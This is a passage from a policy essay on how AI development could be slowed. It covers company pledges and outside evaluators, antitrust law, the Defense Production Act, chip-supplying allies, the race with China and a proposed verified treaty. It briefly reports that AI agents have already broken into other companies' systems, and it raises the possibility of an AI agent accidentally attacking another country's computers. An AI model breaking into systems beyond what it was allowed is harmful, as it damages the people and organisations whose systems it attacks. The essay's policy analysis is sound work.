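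It is much less clear that the method can spread a slowdown. Outside evaluators cost little and may help a company find faults in its products, but a delay gives rivals an opening. A researcher may choose an employer because it is careful, but many customers choose the best model they can buy. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, some users promised to punish its caution by moving to the company that advocated a race to the top.

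Amodei also acknowledges that the method works best for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy and says the company has at times given up revenue or large parts of its lead. Some AI safety researchers who broke with Anthropic disagree, arguing that it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on the practice.

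The dispute is about what would happen if Anthropic dropped out. A commenter on LessWrong illustrated the company's reasoning with numbers. If things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic builds the most powerful AI first, and a 60 per cent chance when anyone else does, then stopping alone would lower humanity's chances by 20 percentage points, however worried Anthropic was about the remaining 20 per cent. The arithmetic is right, but the figures are guesses, and every company can make a similar guess in its own favour. If the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind each believe that their own company is the safest, all three companies will race for the same reason. This reasoning is a better argument for a limit that binds all of them, which Amodei also wants, than for any one company's confidence in itself.

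### Promises without penalties

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei probably believes what he says but objects that sincerity is not enough. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator invited by a company can report a problem but cannot make the company fix it.

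Karpf also doubts that such evaluators can stay independent. They would work beside Anthropic's staff on the same data with the same skills. If they earned a fifth as much, Karpf expects they would eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earned as much, the money would probably come from funders with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, and cites another critic's charge that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

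METR's finding that Anthropic was speeding up is some evidence against the comparison with Enron, because METR published it even though it was awkward for a company that had just called for a slower pace. But publication did Anthropic little harm, and the company was free to carry on as before. The more important test would come when an evaluator wanted to stop a training run and the company disagreed. The accord contains no penalty for a company that overrules its auditor. Anthropic's own waiting period has no penalty either, so the company could shorten it as easily as it adopted it.

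On the night of 12 September, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it. If they did not, he wrote, their statements would prove to be "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the companies already in the lead, "or an election-season psyop." The demand was awkward because he had spent the day highlighting the argument that a slowdown would help China catch up.

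The companies partly met the challenge. OpenAI paused training and shelved a model within 16 days. Anthropic announced its delay eleven weeks later, after the November elections, too late to serve as an election stunt. Still, the small size of these acts supports a more limited version of Sacks's suspicion. The companies proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but accepted 14 for the only volunteer, and they delayed by weeks while asking the government to help them gain a year or two. Race pressure explains the difference without any bad faith, since a company that observed the longer wait alone would lose ground to its rivals.

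## Who has the power to bind AI companies

AI companies face no penalties for breaking their promises to slow down. A government could impose penalties, but its power to do so depends on whom it needs to bind. The American government makes laws that American companies have to obey. It has to bargain with Taiwan and South Korea, which share many of its interests and make most of the advanced chips and memory. It can offer China only a deal between rivals. In the Second World War, the American government ordered its own firms to hold back, bargained with Britain over scarce materials, and fought Germany and Japan.

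### Permission to cooperate, 1941 and 1942

War production often required competitors to agree on who would make what, and such agreements could break American antitrust law. In April 1941, Attorney General Robert Jackson wrote to John Lord O'Brian, the OPM's general counsel, that the Justice Department would not treat a company as breaking the law for carrying out a request that the defence agencies had made and their lawyers had cleared. Industry committees could advise the government, but they could not set policy for their industry or press other firms to comply. The department could still ask a court to stop any practice that turned out to harm the public.

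Jackson's promise bound only the Justice Department, so a customer or competitor could still sue. Congress addressed this in the Small Business Mobilization Act of June 1942. If the chairman of the War Production Board, after consulting the Attorney General, certified that an action was necessary to the war, nobody could start a prosecution or a civil antitrust suit over it. The protection covered only what the chairman had requested or approved, so competitors could not design their own restriction and claim protection for it afterwards.

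### A slowdown agreement under antitrust law

AI companies that agreed to slow down today would have no such protection. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms, but condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. A pact to stop developing new models looks much like an agreement to limit output. Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might refuse to count safety among them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

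The antitrust risk depends on how companies coordinate. Felstead discusses a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement to prosecute. The risk is greater if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, because one company's failed test then stops another company's work. A formal pact between the companies carries the most risk. Yet a pact needs frequent checks and a penalty for cheating to survive the pressure to race, and those features would prove to a court that an agreement exists.

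On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers would have to prove an agreement, which would be difficult because the leaders endorsed a slowdown without naming a date or an amount, and the delays OpenAI and Anthropic later announced did not depend on each other.

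An earlier statement from Anthropic is more awkward for the company. Felstead quotes an essay in which Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The statement alone is not an agreement, but a rival that publicly matched it might appear to have accepted an offer. The cost of a suit can also discourage companies before any court rules. A company that loses can owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not.

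Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. They were probably both right. Each company can admit outside evaluators without consulting its rivals, but common limits on the pace of progress would require coordination, and Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support".

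In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published experts' answers to the question in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would resemble Jackson's letter, while an exemption would resemble the certificates of 1942. The experts have good reason to be wary of an exemption, since companies that had one could use safety talks to divide up customers or keep prices high. But guidance would not stop the subscribers' suit, just as Jackson's letter would not have stopped a suit in 1941.

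Guidance would at least have to come faster than it does now. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department often take months to review a proposed collaboration. The two agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new guidelines. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) published a draft amendment that combined an antitrust exemption related to AI with limits on its use and would have preserved private suits over anything outside the exemption.

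A cap on capabilities research would be easier to defend than a pause. A capped company would have more compute for its customers, so the output they buy would rise at first. They would still lose later, because they would wait longer for better models. Felstead prefers a law that requires companies to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but sees no sign that Congress will pass one soon.

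### The Defense Production Act

Congress rebuilt much of the WPB's authority in the Defense Production Act of September 1950, three months into the Korean War. The Act lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before others and allocate materials, services and facilities. Congress let several of the Act's other powers lapse in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and cap prices and wages, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A president could therefore try to use the Act to ration chips, but not to cap their prices as the OPA did for tyres.

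Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), but the powers lapsed from October to November 2025. They were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding law extended them to 11 December, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed the law on 2 September, after the Senate passed it 90 to 6.

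Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the part that matters most to a voluntary slowdown, does not expire. It lets companies make voluntary agreements with government approval and gives them a limited antitrust defence for carrying out those agreements. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or to preparations for it. Trump made such a finding on 11 June 2026 in a memorandum to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about munitions and supply chains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

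Nuclear companies already use section 708 to cooperate on mining, enriching and reprocessing fuel. In April the Justice Department approved their updated agreement after consulting the Federal Trade Commission, and both agencies and the Department of Energy monitor the work, according to the Justice Department's announcement of the approval. This is close to the 1942 system, in which officials approved specific conduct in advance.

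AI companies could ask for the same treatment as the nuclear companies without a new law. They would need the president as a sponsor. The nuclear companies are trying to increase supply, but AI companies would have to show that slower research helps the national defence. They could make a reasonable case, because the Defense Production Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and AI agents have already broken into other companies' systems. Approval would remove much of the legal risk from an agreement with frequent checks. But the agreement would still be voluntary, so a company could leave if a rival pulled ahead.

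### Whether the Act could limit computing

The allocation power is the part of the Act that could bind a company against its will. It lets the president allocate "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as the national defence requires (quoted in Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). Read literally, this would let an agency allot each AI company chip-hours for capabilities research, much as the WPB allotted steel under the Controlled Materials Plan. During the Korean War the government used the power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers, but later presidents have hardly used it.

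The law also limits when the president can control the civilian market. The president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting normal civilian supplies enough to cause appreciable hardship, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). These conditions fit a military that cannot buy enough chips, but they are a poor fit for a government that has all the chips it needs and wants companies to do less research with theirs.

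The AI Futures Project has argued that the government could already require companies to slow down. A reader commenting on its blog replied that Congress wrote the allocation power to push factories to produce more, and that using it to make data centres produce less would reverse its purpose. This objection is only partly right. The limitation orders of 1942 made refrigerator firms produce less, and Korean War rationing also held back civilian producers. But in both cases the metal went to arms makers, whereas a cap on capabilities research would free compute for ordinary customers, whose chatbots are not a defence need.

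Courts would probably take the objection seriously. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, partly because judges doubt that an ambiguous law gives the executive vast new powers. It is also unclear whether the Act can force a company to make something it does not already sell, but a cap would not require that. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests keeping the allocation power for an emergency. A large AI-driven attack on hospitals or power grids would greatly strengthen the case for using it.

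So far the government has used or threatened to use the Defense Production Act mainly to increase supply. On 13 March 2026 the Department of Energy ordered Sable Offshore, a Houston oil company, to resume pumping in California. The order overrode state regulators, who had kept a pipeline shut after a spill in 2015, and relied on a Justice Department opinion issued days earlier, according to *Trump Wields Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels* (Dodge and Tucker, 2026). A president who wanted faster AI development could try the same argument against New York's moratorium on data centres.

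On 24 February Hegseth warned Amodei that the government might invoke the Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms. The threat was aimed at removing a limit, since Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought the law was unclear but that the Act's broad allocation language somewhat favoured the government. Hegseth did not necessarily need to win in court. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who writes that at times "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" to get a result by consultation.

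The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argued that the government could also use the Act to buy advanced chips for a public cloud. This could slow AI companies by taking chips they wanted. Suppose a supplier ships 100,000 chips a month and must fill a government priority order for 30,000 first. AI companies would get the other 70,000, but they could still use all of those for capabilities research.

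The Act is more useful for finding out what companies do. President Joe Biden used its information-gathering powers in an order, since rescinded, that required AI companies to report on their training runs and safety tests. A future president could require companies to report their chip-hours in the same way, though the next administration could rescind that order too. The criminal penalty for breaking an allocation order is also weak. It is still a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, as it was under the Controlled Materials Plan. Executives might fear prison, but the fine would be unlikely to deter a company that spends more than $100 million a day on compute.

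A House bill to renew the Defense Production Act until 2031 would let the president use the Act's priority and allocation powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. The restriction would be modest, because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves, but it suggests that Congress would not welcome a broad reading of the Act.

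A new law would be a safer basis for a cap, but readers of the AI Futures Project's blog disagreed about how long it would take. One estimated four to six years to pass a bill, fund an agency, write the rules and defend them in court. Another answered that Congress had passed laws within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Wartime price control took six months. Roosevelt asked for it in July 1941, and Congress passed it after Pearl Harbor. An existing bill and an agency already at work probably did more to speed its passage than the shock of the attack.

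### Allies without a common government

On 26 January 1942 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill created the Combined Raw Materials Board to share scarce materials between their countries and the other allies. It had one American member, William Batt of the WPB, and one British member, Sir Clive Baillieu. They agreed on how much rubber, tin or copper each country should have. The board could not give orders to either government, so each carried out the recommendations through its own controls.

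The arrangement worked partly because each side had things the other needed. After the fall of Malaya, the largest remaining source of natural rubber was Ceylon, a British colony. The United States had far more industrial capacity and later sent synthetic rubber to Britain. A government that ignored the board's advice risked losing supplies it could not replace. The bargain was unequal, because Britain depended heavily on American aid, but neither side wanted the other to run short of weapons.

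Both governments also controlled their own factories. When the board agreed that American manufacturers should have less tin, the WPB could cut their supply. If the United States had only appealed to manufacturers, the British member could have had little confidence that they would use less. Similarly, Washington cannot easily ask Taiwan or South Korea today to help enforce a limit on AI that it has declined to put on its own companies.

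Amodei's plan includes a stage in which companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. The countries that supply the chips would have real influence over such an agreement. They include Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Like Britain and the United States in 1942, none of these countries can build the product alone.

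Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, shows how dependence on a few chip suppliers could support an international agreement. Countries would set up their own regulators, and an international agency would check them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Only countries that passed the checks could import the most advanced chips. This restriction would be easier to enforce than controls on nuclear trade. Belfield reports that each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

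Chip makers have less reason to oppose a cap on the research share of compute than a ceiling on total compute, because only the ceiling would reduce the number of chips that companies buy. Under a ceiling, Taiwan and South Korea would lose chip sales because of a policy that mainly affects American companies. Belfield's plan also assumes that better AI will keep requiring more compute. If companies learned to make much better models with few chips, refusing to sell them chips would be a much weaker penalty.

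The allies in 1942 were fighting the same war, which made a temporary shortage in one country bearable. Allied governments today disagree about how dangerous AI is. A country with no frontier company might welcome a slower race, since it would lose little, or it might invite American companies to build data centres where a cap would not apply. American law could close that loophole by applying the cap to a company's computing wherever it takes place.

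### Slowing down with a rival behind

Amodei argues that the United States can slow down only by as much as its lead over China. Simple arithmetic supports this. Let L be the lead, measured in months of progress at the present pace. Suppose American companies slow to a fraction v of that pace while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The lead shrinks by (1 − v) months each month, so it is gone after

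t = L / (1 − v) months.

By the time a rival catches up, the American companies are (1 − v) × t = L months behind where they would otherwise have been, where v is their pace as a fraction of normal, t is the number of months until they are caught, and L is their original lead in months. With a six-month lead, companies that halved their pace would be caught after 12 months, and companies that slowed by a quarter would be caught after 24. In both cases, the slowdown would have delayed them by six months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues similarly estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an American pause would provide about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

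The calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. It probably does to some extent, because followers copy published methods and learn from the leader's products. If Chinese companies slowed to 80 per cent of their present pace because there was less to copy, while American companies halved theirs, the gap would close by 0.3 months each month. A six-month lead would then last 20 months, and the Americans would gain ten months of delay. Stolen models would close the gap faster, which is one reason Anthropic wants to protect its model weights before it trains the next generation.

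A 15 per cent cap on research compute would gradually use up American companies' lead over Chinese companies. If American companies' compute tripled every year, a 12-month lead would last about two years, provided Chinese companies kept their pace. They might fall behind that pace, since by Parrack's figures American companies would still have more research compute in total.

Competition with China limits how much the United States can do alone, but it does not justify doing nothing. A country with a six-month lead could use some of it for safety research and still be ahead. Competition among American companies is a separate problem. If OpenAI and Anthropic speed up for fear of falling behind each other, a common limit would remove that pressure whatever China does.

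### Talks between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

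Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. A written promise would still have covered only how armies use AI, and neither country has agreed to limit compute or the pace of research. The incident channel may be the most practical result. If an AI agent from one country accidentally attacked computers in the other, officials could explain the mistake before anyone retaliated.

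Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine why promises between rivals are hard to believe. Some analysts think a country with much better AI than any other could gain a decisive advantage, imposing its will on every rival and staying on top. Patell and Guest are not sure this is possible, but a government that feared a rival would gain such an advantage might attack first. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use such power to threaten their survival.

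Public embarrassment may deter a government from breaking a promise of restraint now, but it would matter far less to one that no longer needed other countries. A government with aggressive plans could therefore promise restraint, wait until it had the advantage and then break its word. Governments also change, so a sincere promise may not bind the next president. Patell and Guest think a government could still reassure its rivals if it only had to reduce their fear, not eliminate it, because rivals are unsure whether anyone can gain such an advantage.

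Their study also shows why the American domestic case and the Chinese one affect each other. In 2017 Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as evidence of American state power. Beijing may therefore see a race among American companies as a race by the United States. A binding cap on those companies would be a more convincing signal than a speech, because the country would give something up immediately and others could verify the cap.

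### A verified treaty and its problems

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to progress toward superintelligence. Countries would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and license those between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also restrict research into better training methods, because smaller models could still improve if only large runs were banned.

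Intelligence agencies and police would help find existing chips using sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to data centres until engineers could build reliable controls into the chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site.

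The treaty would need inspections that can find small groups of chips. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the banned level, but 130 could reach it in three months and would cost about $4 million at the 2025 price. A government could hide 130 chips in one building, so inspectors could not rely on satellite photographs or electricity meters alone.

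The low threshold leaves some room for error, because a single run just above it would not produce superintelligence. Anyone cheating would need many larger experiments, which would be easier to notice. But several models in 2025 had already used four or five times the limit, and better methods will allow future models to do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues expect governments to adjust the thresholds and accept that advances in AI could make the plan less effective.

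They list other drawbacks. The world would go without useful AI systems, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and parts of the enforcement system might help authoritarian governments. They accept these drawbacks because they consider the danger of continuing unacceptable. A government that thought the chance of catastrophe was tiny would reach the opposite conclusion. They also acknowledge that political support for the treaty does not yet exist.

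The hardest practical objection came from a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, who noted that the United States and the Soviet Union did not begin this kind of mutual inspection until 1988, after decades of negotiation over weapons whose effects everybody had seen. The comparison is discouraging, but it gives the treaty's supporters a reason to start with smaller steps. In the new dialogue, the two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or let their experts test methods for checking how chips are being used, long before either accepted a limit.

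### The wartime state and today's governments compared

The table sets the American home front beside the relationships that a limit on AI would have to work through.

| | American home front, 1942–45 | American AI companies | Allied governments | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared enemy | Germany and Japan | None, though many executives fear AI itself | China for some, AI for others | AI itself, if both governments come to fear it |
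| Penalties | Prison, fines, lost licences and lost supplies | None for breaking a pledge; Congress could add them | Refusal to supply chips or equipment | Sanctions, or a return to racing |
| Monitoring | Mill orders, coupons, local boards | Outside evaluators whom the companies invite | Records of chip sales, inspections if members agree | Inspectors and intelligence agencies |
| Expected end | Victory | No agreed date | No agreed date | Perhaps decades |
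| Public consent | 71% approved of freezing wages and food costs in 1942 | 64% think AI is developing too fast | Varies by region | Untested |

The American figure for 2026 comes from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published in October. Majorities of both parties said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent of adults said too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*.

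Both shares are close to the wartime one, but people in 1942 were approving a rule that would freeze their own wages, while people in 2026 were giving an opinion on how fast someone else's industry should move. Their support could weaken if a limit led to job losses or if a Chinese company released a clearly better model. It could also hold up better than wartime support, because ordinary users would give up very little under a cap on research and might get faster service.

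Consent is less certain elsewhere. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Europe and North America were more nervous about AI, while people in Asia and Latin America were more excited. Europeans might accept a slowdown more readily than people in the Asian countries that make the chips. Public opinion also has less direct influence on the Chinese government, so a treaty would depend mainly on how dangerous a few leaders thought AI was.

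The lack of an end date may be the hardest difference to overcome. Americans accepted rationing partly because they expected it to end with the war. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, while Scher and colleagues would maintain their halt until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. Congress could set a domestic cap to expire unless renewed. The Defense Production Act, passed for the Korean War, shows the value and the weakness of this method. Congress has dropped the Act's most intrusive powers and can amend the rest at each renewal, but the Act is still in force 76 years later.
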